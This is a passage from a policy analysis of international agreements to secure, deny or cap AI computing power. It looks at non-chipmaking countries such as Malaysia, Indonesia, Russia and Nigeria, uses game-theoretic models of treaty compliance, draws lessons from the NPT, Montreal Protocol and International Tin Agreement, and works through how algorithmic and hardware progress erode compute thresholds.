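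Malaysia may be more willing than able to keep that promise. In July 2026 it added rules on the export and transit of American AI chips, and it plans a law requiring data centres to disclose how many controlled GPUs they import. But The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the trade ministry did not yet have details of data centre operators' Chinese customers. Some operators may not know who uses the chips either, because they rent space and power to companies that bring their own chips and find their own users.

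Malaysia's cooperation would be hard to replace in the first years of an agreement to deny computing power to China. If Malaysia refused, the United States could stop new chips from reaching it, but the chips already there could go on serving Chinese customers for several years, until they wore out or fell too far behind newer ones. After that, Malaysia's cooperation would matter less, as long as American chips were still the best available.

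Malaysia has at least considered Chinese chips as an alternative to American ones. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day. A country that could buy enough Chinese chips would have less to fear from an American cutoff, and so less reason to keep its Nvidia chips from reaching China. Using Chinese chips would not in itself defeat an agreement to deny American ones to China.

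### Indonesia's minerals and data centres

Indonesia has no advanced fab, and its small chip industry consists mainly of assembly and testing. The government's plans start with design, packaging and processing the country's own silica. That sequence makes sense, but it leaves leading-edge fabrication several decades away.

Indonesia's minerals give it more influence than its chips do. It is one of the largest exporters of tin, the main ingredient of the solder that connects chips to circuit boards. A sudden halt in tin exports would raise prices and cause shortages, but buyers could probably adjust within a year or two by using tin from other countries and from recycled scrap. Indonesia has shown that it will use such leverage. It mines over half of the world's nickel, and in 2020 it banned exports of nickel ore to make companies build smelters in the country. Chinese companies built most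 of them. Nickel, however, matters much more for steel and batteries than for AI chips.

Indonesia is a more immediate concern as a host. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai start-up had gained the use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre, through a local telecoms company. At roughly 36,000 points of total processing performance for each chip, the cluster would score

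2,300 × 36,000 ≈ 83 million

That is about seven times the limit Washington set a year later for renting computing power to Chinese companies. The arrangement did not appear to break the rules at the time. Like Malaysia, Indonesia now needs American licences for such chips, and the same suppliers can cut it off.

Indonesia's government wants computing power under its own control. A draft national AI roadmap in 2025 proposed a state-backed fund for AI projects. In January 2025 Indonesia joined BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India. That July the group's leaders called for AI governance centred on the United Nations and defended each country's right to develop the technology. Indonesia would therefore be an awkward but probably not hostile partner for an agreement written by the United States and China.

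### Russia's old fabs and Chinese suppliers

Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, makes chips at about 180nm to 90nm, including those in bank and transport cards. Russian companies have designed more advanced processors, but they relied on TSMC to make them until Taiwan joined the sanctions over the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

In 2025 a Russian centre finished a lithography machine for 350nm chips, a node that the leading companies reached in the mid-1990s. A research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences has proposed a much bolder roadmap, with machines for chips below 10nm between 2033 and 2036. They would use light of 11.2 nanometres, compared with 13.5 in ASML's EUV machines. By the Rayleigh criterion, the same optics and process could then print features about 17 percent finer:

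1 − 11.2 / 13.5 ≈ 17%

Mirrors and resist designed for 13.5-nanometre light do not work as well at 11.2 nanometres, so Russia would have to develop its own. ASML took eighteen years to develop EUV with the industry's best suppliers, most of which Russia cannot use. Russia also has a small chip industry and few customers. Its target dates are better read as ambitions than as forecasts.

Until then Russia depends on imports. American officials said in 2024 that China had supplied nearly 90 percent of Russia's imported microelectronics in 2023. Some were Western chips that traders had resold. President Vladimir Putin said in 2023 that a foreign monopoly on AI would be unacceptable and dangerous for Russia, but Russia now depends on China for chips instead of on its earlier suppliers.

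Securing the supply of AI chips does not require Russia. It mines a large share of the world's palladium, which some packaging uses in small amounts, but chipmakers have substitutes. Russia also could not supply China with anything that would defeat a denial agreement.

A ceiling is harder because Russia has nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft would let members bomb a data centre as a last resort, but that threat is hardly credible against Russia. Members would have to control Russia's chip supply instead, which means relying on China to stop the sales. If China signed and enforced the ceiling, Russia could build only with its existing stock and what it could smuggle. If China let the sales continue, Russia could become the place for banned work. Russia can also veto action by the UN Security Council and block new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so a ceiling that depended on either body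 for enforcement would need Russian consent from the start.

### Nigeria's population and its vote

Nigeria has no leading-edge fab and no plan to build one. It has about 240 million people, and the United Nations projects about 376 million by 2054, almost as many as in the United States. The size of its market for AI chips will also depend on income and electricity. The national grid typically delivers only 4,000 to 5,000 megawatts, and the data centres around Lagos are small by international standards.

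Nigeria mines tin, lithium and tantalum. Capacitors and the wiring inside chips both use tantalum, but the Democratic Republic of Congo, Rwanda and Brazil mine it too. Losing Nigeria's supply would raise tantalum prices for a while but would not stop chip production.

Nigeria's 2024 draft national AI strategy makes affordable high-performance computing one of its main aims. Nigerian developers now mostly rent this computing power abroad, so a rule limiting rentals would affect them more than a rule on owning chips.

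Nigeria's main influence is diplomatic. It has one of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, but African countries together have 54. If a conference of all UN members required a two-thirds majority, 65 votes could block a decision, so a united African group would need only eleven more. The General Assembly cannot stop TSMC from exporting chips, and the chipmaking countries could sign an agreement without consulting it. Nigeria would matter much more if those countries wanted a universal treaty.

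### Whether governments without fabs need to sign

None of the five countries has an industry association on the World Semiconductor Council. They do not vote as a bloc in the UN General Assembly. In March 2022 Malaysia, Indonesia and Nigeria voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while India abstained. In December 2024 Russia voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons and India abstained. India, Indonesia and Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in 2023, as did China and the United States, but Malaysia and Russia did not.

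| Country | Membership that matters | Necessary in 2026? | What could make it necessary by 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Pax Silica, Wassenaar, BRICS | No | An advanced fab, or a large share of advanced packaging |
| Malaysia | BRICS partner | Borderline, for denial | Packaging for AI chips |
| Indonesia | BRICS | No | Large data centres with chips from several suppliers |
| Russia | Security Council, Wassenaar, BRICS | No, if China enforces a ceiling | Its own advanced lithography |
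| Nigeria | BRICS partner, African Union | No | A universal treaty, or a ceiling that small clusters can break |

The argument for a small agreement is that the chipmaking countries can control the others through supply. Within days of the new American rule, Malaysia promised to comply. Its data centres need new chips every few years, so a host country that cheats can benefit only until its chips need replacing. Each extra signatory also brings its own demands and, in some designs, a veto.

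The opposing case is that breaking a training limit takes few resources. A thousand H100s, enough to break MIRI's limit within two weeks, would cost about $31 million and use roughly a megawatt of power. Nigeria or Indonesia could host that many without straining its budget or its grid. A company looking for a safe place to carry out banned training needs only one willing government, so it would not help if Malaysia and India complied but a third country accepted the work.

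Better algorithms would make the problem worse. Five years of the trend that Scher and colleagues cite would cut the computation needed by a factor of 243, so about four H100s could do what a thousand had done at the start:

1,000 / 243 ≈ 4

No supplier could keep track of clusters that small. The host country's government would have to be willing to find them through its own police, tax offices and electricity companies.

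Whether an agreement lasts could depend on how much these countries resent it. India refused to sign the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons because it allowed five countries to keep theirs. In 1974 India tested a bomb, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country shut out of an AI agreement would struggle much more to build its own advanced chips than India did to build a bomb, because it would need hundreds of specialised suppliers. It would be more likely to resist by hosting other people's chips, or by not looking for them on its territory.

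The two arguments apply to different agreements. The chipmaking countries can by themselves run an agreement to secure supply. They can probably run a denial agreement too, with Malaysia's help in the early years, until Chinese companies have enough good chips of their own to export. A ceiling can also start with the chipmaking countries, because China would be a member, so a host would have no major outside supplier. But the longer the ceiling lasts, the more it needs inspectors and cooperative police in countries that have never made chips.

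Most of these governments say they want access to chips. India wants a secure supply of its own, Malaysia wants its data centres to stay open, and Nigeria wants computing power that its developers can afford. Members could offer all three a guaranteed right to rent monitored chips in exchange for inspections, and would give up little by doing so. MIRI's draft includes rentals but does not guarantee them. A government that expected to lose access at any moment would have little reason to search its own data centres on the members' behalf.

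## Whether an agreement could last thirty years

No court could force the United States or China to obey an agreement on AI chips, so the agreement would last only while each important member expected to gain more by complying than by cheating. Game theorists study such agreements as repeated games, in which the same players choose every year whether to comply. Whether they comply depends mainly on how fast the others respond to a breach and how much each player cares about later years.

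### Cheating, discovery and response

Suppose two governments have agreed to limit their AI chips. In a year when both comply, each gains 3 units of benefit. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. In any single year, each government therefore gains more by cheating, whatever the other does.

Over many years, a cheat also gives up later gains. Assume that once the other side discovers the breach, it stops complying too, so both gain 1 a year from then on. Assume also that governments value next year at 0.9 of this one. If discovery takes n years, complying pays at least as well as cheating when

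3 ≥ 5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 1 × 0.9ⁿ

The right-hand side is the cheat's average yearly gain, with early years counting for more. The condition reduces to 0.9ⁿ ≥ 0.5, so

n ≤ ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

If there is also a 5 percent chance each year that the agreement will end for some other reason, governments value next year's gains from it at 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the limit falls to about 4.4 years. Doubts about whether an agreement will last make cheating more attractive, even to a government that wants it to last.

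A bigger prize also shortens the time the other side has to detect cheating. If cheating alone were worth 9 a year instead of 5, the other side would have to discover it within 2.7 years, even without the 5 percent risk. If it gave one side a permanent lead, the threat of ending the agreement would not deter cheating. But a government that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would expect it to kill everyone, including its builders, and would see no prize in cheating. Whether a ceiling could hold depends partly on which of these outcomes governments expect.

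If the agreement were set to end in 2056, neither side would have future gains to lose by cheating in the final year, so both would cheat. Each could foresee this, so neither would have a reason to comply the year before, and so on back to the start. Governments rarely think so far ahead, but this is still a good reason to leave the end date open.

Slow fab construction would delay both a cheating government and the members responding to it. A government building a secret fab as fast as TSMC built in Arizona would get no chips from it for about four years, so the others would have those four years plus another 4.4 to find it. But if the members had closed their own fabs, they would need at least four years to resume production after discovering a breach, so they would have to discover it within about five months to stay inside the 4.4-year limit. Members would be much better able to respond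 if they kept their fabs running under inspection than if they dismantled them.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* applies similar reasoning to a pause in which the leading country is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it had been learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes.

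In this model, inspectors discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they find it within w months is

1 − e^(−m × w)

Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out undetected and 1.0 if both race. Inspections remove the temptation to cheat if

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

Inspections also cost each country 27m. Neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the others have at least 6.9 months to respond.

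In the example, compute doubles every six months during the pause, so the time a secret programme needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 6.9 months after 18.9 months, and to 5.7 months after two years. Once it is below 6.9 months, enough inspection to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement was worth to its members.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
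|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Both countries carry out verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The months are illustrative, because no evidence establishes the values of survival and control used to calculate the payoffs. The model also sets a low standard for deterrence. With just enough inspection to remove the temptation to cheat, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

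The model is more reliable on the direction of the effects than on the dates. In it, the time to respond shrinks because chips accumulate, and a cap on chip production like the one in MIRI's draft would slow that accumulation. China's progress would work against a cap, which should be easier to sustain while one country is clearly ahead, although the country behind has less reason to want one then.

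### The arithmetic of many parties

An agreement can also end because a party leaves openly. If each party has an independent 2 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that a given party stays for thirty years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. The chance that all k parties stay is 0.98^(30k).

| Parties that must all stay | 0.2% chance of leaving each year | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 74% | 55% |
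| Two | 89% | 55% | 30% |
| Seven | 66% | 12% | 1.4% |

A workable ceiling would need roughly seven governments at the start. For an even chance that all seven stay until 2056, each could have only about a 0.33 percent chance of leaving in any year, or about one departure per government every three centuries.

The calculation treats departures as unrelated, which is doubtful. A war over Taiwan or a sudden advance in AI could drive several governments out at once. If all seven always left together, the agreement would have a 55 percent chance of lasting thirty years, the same as for one party. With shared causes, a 2 percent yearly risk for each party therefore gives a chance between 1.4 and 55 percent. Governments also react to each other. The remaining members might offer a wavering partner better terms or start preparing to leave themselves.

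An agreement could survive the loss of one member. A ceiling would probably collapse if either the United States or China left, but those two could put heavy pressure on any of the other five to stay. For a ceiling, the two-party figure of 30 percent is therefore a better guide than the seven-party figure of 1.4 percent. In a denial agreement, a supplier's departure might matter little by year twenty if other members had learned to make its product.

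### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and commits its other members not to acquire them. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190 members, or 191 with North Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan refused to sign, and North Korea left in 2003, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty NPT opened for signature*.

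The NPT has had one withdrawal in 56 years. Even if it had averaged only 100 members, each member's chance of leaving in any year would have been less than 0.02 percent. At that rate, the chance that seven parties would all stay for thirty years is about 96 percent. But most NPT members never had both the means and the wish to build a bomb, and three countries that wanted one never joined. All seven governments in a chip agreement would have something valuable to sell or build if they left.

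The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to continue it. They extended it indefinitely on 11 May 1995. According to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the package that supported the extension included a stronger system of reviews. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue.

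The 2026 conference to review the nuclear nonproliferation treaty failed to reach agreement over Iran. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute* reports that the conference chair said an important reason was a line in the draft that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran that February. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had not let inspectors into the nuclear sites the United States bombed in 2025.

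By November, Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* (2026) reported that withdrawal bills were ready, and that the chairman of parliament's security committee said parliament would pass them quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave. If Iran left, the treaty would probably survive, as it did after North Korea withdrew, but Iran's neighbours would have more reason to reconsider their own membership.

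Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and can be counted at the factory. In both cases, members of an agreement can offer access for peaceful use in return for restraint. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest countries keep their arsenals, whereas a shared ceiling on computing power would restrict the two leaders in AI. That ceiling would also have to be revised as the technology advanced, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little since 1970.

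### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosols. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites it as a case in which nearly every country took part. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few factories to regulate. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which made staying out expensive. Poorer members had extra time to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 helped pay their costs.

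The protocol had an advantage that a ceiling on compute would lack, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and some expected to profit from the change. Owners of refrigerators lost very little. Developers have no substitute for large training runs if the agreement is meant to stop what those runs produce. MIRI's draft offers continued use of existing models, which does little to replace the new models the agreement would prevent.

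Even under this successful agreement, a serious breach went undetected for years. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, but scientists did not report the rise until 2018. Other researchers then traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. The six-year delay is close to the 6.6-year limit in the simple game and longer than the 4.4-year limit. A secret training run, unlike CFC emissions, also leaves no trace in the atmosphere that any country can measure.

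Like the products covered by the protocol, chips do come from a small number of producers, and governments already restrict trade in them. A denial agreement uses the same trade restrictions but offers China nothing for accepting them. A ceiling would need to offer China something in return, and it could.

### The International Tin Agreement

The International Tin Agreement is the closest of these precedents to an agreement on supply. From 1956, producing and consuming countries tried to keep the price of tin within a band. A manager bought tin when the price was low and sold it when the price was high, and the members could also limit producers' exports. They renewed the agreement several times, so it lasted almost thirty years.

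The high price brought in tin from producers outside the agreement, including Brazil, and encouraged manufacturers to use aluminium instead. The manager kept buying to support the price until his money ran out in October 1985. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin, and the price roughly halved. Outsiders had benefited from the members' restraint much as South Korean memory makers did under the US–Japan agreement.

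Leading-edge chipmakers face less of this danger at first, because a new competitor needs decades to catch up, while a tin mine takes a few years to open. Over thirty years the difference shrinks, especially if an agreement keeps chip prices high enough to pay for new entrants. A shared reserve would also work worse for AI chips than for tin, because a stockpile of AI processors loses most of its value within a few years, while tin keeps for decades. Partners who wanted insurance against a shortage would do better to reserve fab capacity, or to store materials and machine parts.

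### What research on treaties adds

Most governments stay in most treaties. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, a small number for thousands of agreements with many members each. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos found in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that governments are more likely to choose a limited term when they are unsure how an agreement's benefits will turn out. This suggests that governments would hesitate to sign a ceiling on AI with no end date.

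Limits between military rivals are harder to sustain than treaties in general. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 both had unlimited duration. The United States left the first in 2002, after thirty years, and the second in 2019, after about thirty-two. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the United States blamed Russian violations for its departure from the INF Treaty. These cases show that rivals can keep a limit in place for three decades, but many proposed limits never came into force, so a new agreement's prospects are worse than these two suggest.

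In a 2020 study discussed in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a country. That problem would be severe for inspections of military data centres. A treaty can also end without having failed. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of GATT, whose members carried its rules over into the World Trade Organization. A chip agreement might likewise last through a series of versions, each replacing the one before.

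### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A compute threshold permits more capable models every year if algorithms improve. If a capability needs N operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

N / rᵗ

For a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today, the requirement after five years would be

- at threefold yearly improvement: 10²⁶ / 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³
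- at sixfold yearly improvement: 10²⁶ / 6⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10²²

The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then in 4.2 years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation runs while staying under the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft. At a factor of six, it would take 2.6 years.

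Estimates of the rate differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the cost of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold a year for modern models.

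Some newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central figure of about 9 times a year for models with the most efficient algorithms, with a range of 3 to 40. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Reaching a known level may be faster than extending the frontier, because followers already know what works.

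| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after five years | Years until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.6 |
| 9 times | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 2.1 |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of the better-known estimates, which imply halving times of 6 to 8 months, although some concern training and others concern use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data. A ban on algorithm research alone would not cover that source, but MIRI's draft also covers preparing and generating data.

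Thirty more years of sixfold annual improvement, to 2056, would reduce 10²⁶ operations to about 450. That is too few to train a large AI model, so the rate must slow well before then. Past gains were also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of its measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the move from an older network design to the transformer that modern language models use. A yearly average is therefore little help in predicting when the next such change will come.

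The gains depend on scale, according to the same research. For training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, which are tiny by current standards, methods may have improved only 20-fold over ten years, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. If this pattern continues, a small hidden cluster would gain less from new methods than a large inspected one.

A research ban could slow the erosion but not undo it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make a published method secret again. He thinks a secret programme would be easier to notice because few researchers are able to advance the frontier. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

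Trained models are even harder to control than methods. A developer may need 10,000 chips or more to train a frontier model, but can then run it on a few. Barnett doubts that a government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A developer can also make an existing model more capable by letting it work for longer on each problem, and a limit on training does not prevent this. Enforcing a ceiling that starts after someone has built a dangerous model would require monitoring far more chips.

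### New chips and the slowing of miniaturisation

Hardware would erode a limit too, though more slowly. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.3 times a year in the operations a buyer gets per dollar. Over thirty years that comes to

1.3³⁰ ≈ 2,600

If the trend held until 2056, the $31 million cost of a thousand H100s' computing power would fall to about $12,000.

That trend may not last either. Silicon atoms are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, and the smallest structures in a modern transistor are only a few dozen atoms across. Chip designers have also made AI chips faster by using fewer bits for each number, from 32 down to 4 in some operations, and they can't go much lower. Stacking dies and improving the connections between chips could keep total performance rising for some time, but would require more power and cooling.

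If miniaturisation slowed, China could catch up with the leaders more easily, and countries such as India could become useful suppliers because their processes would no longer be far behind. Buyers would then have more sources, which would help an agreement to secure supply but weaken one to deny it. An agreement to set a ceiling would need more signatories, but large computing projects would stay large and expensive, so inspectors would find them more easily.

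A new kind of chip could change who has to agree much faster. Engineers are working on chips that calculate with light or inside the memory, and some of these designs use older processes that do not need EUV. If one of them became competitive for AI, ASML could lose its position, and dozens of older fabs would matter. Barnett considers a new way of making AI chips without huge factories unlikely in the near term, because manufacturing methods have taken decades to mature. But thirty years is long enough for that, as it was for EUV.

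MIRI's draft, *If Anyone Builds It*, defines an AI chip as a type of advanced chip, and an advanced chip as one made at 28nm or below. A light-based processor made at 45nm would apparently fall outside the definition, however fast it was. Negotiators could close this gap by defining AI chips by what they can do, not how they are made.

### Designs meant to last

Review dates let members correct such gaps before they become reasons to leave. MIRI's draft schedules reviews every three years, but in the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the pause would stop being sustainable well before the first one. Reviews must also change the inspections as well as the limits. In the same example, a cheat needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, so a rule that inspectors should find any breach within a year works. After a year of the pause, the cheat needs only 8.6 months, so inspectors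 who took ten months would meet the standard and still be too late.

The NPT's record suggests that no part of an agreement should depend on a successful conference. The treaty's limits and inspections remained in force after three review conferences failed because they did not need renewal. But a compute threshold becomes less effective if it is left unchanged, because it allows more capable models each year.

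Negotiators could settle this in advance by writing a schedule into the agreement that lowers the threshold by a set amount each year unless the members vote otherwise. The Montreal Protocol used a timetable of cuts, and its members can tighten it for chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. But a schedule for compute could not run for long. If the threshold fell threefold each year to match progress, MIRI's sixteen-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would drop to about a fifteenth of one chip after five years. Research limits, or better checks on how chips are used, would have to take over before then.

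The version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It would let a council of fifteen, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, change a threshold by majority vote. Changes to the treaty's main text would need every member's acceptance. The later version by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China a veto over both kinds of change. Majority voting would allow faster changes, but neither country is likely to accept a limit that the other members could lower over its objections.

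Sharing the benefits makes compliance worth more. In the repeated game, if each side gained 4 a year from mutual restraint instead of 3, the time allowed for discovery would double, from 6.6 years to 13.2. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These benefits would have to continue throughout the agreement, for example as a yearly supply of computing power, because a single payment at signing would give a government no reason to stay.

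Limits on chipmaking machines would probably outlast limits on chips. Suppose a country with a million AI chips leaves an agreement, and each chip works for five years. If the chips' ages are evenly spread and the country cannot buy or make more, it has about 400,000 left after three years and none after five. If it also has its own chipmaking machines and the parts to run them, it can keep its stock from shrinking. This is why MIRI's draft is stricter about sales of machines than about sales of chips.

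Countries without these machines would see such a rule as permanent dependence. China is spending heavily to end its dependence, and India wants its own advanced fabs. These countries would have more reason to accept limits on machines if the members that owned them promised a steady supply of chips and would lose something by breaking the promise. The agreement could also define its members by what they make instead of naming today's companies, since most of the companies on a list drafted in 1996 would have been the wrong ones by 2026. A country that built its own EUV machines would then come under the same rules as the Netherlands. If China does so in the late 2030s, limits on tools will work only if Beijing restricts its own toolmakers too.
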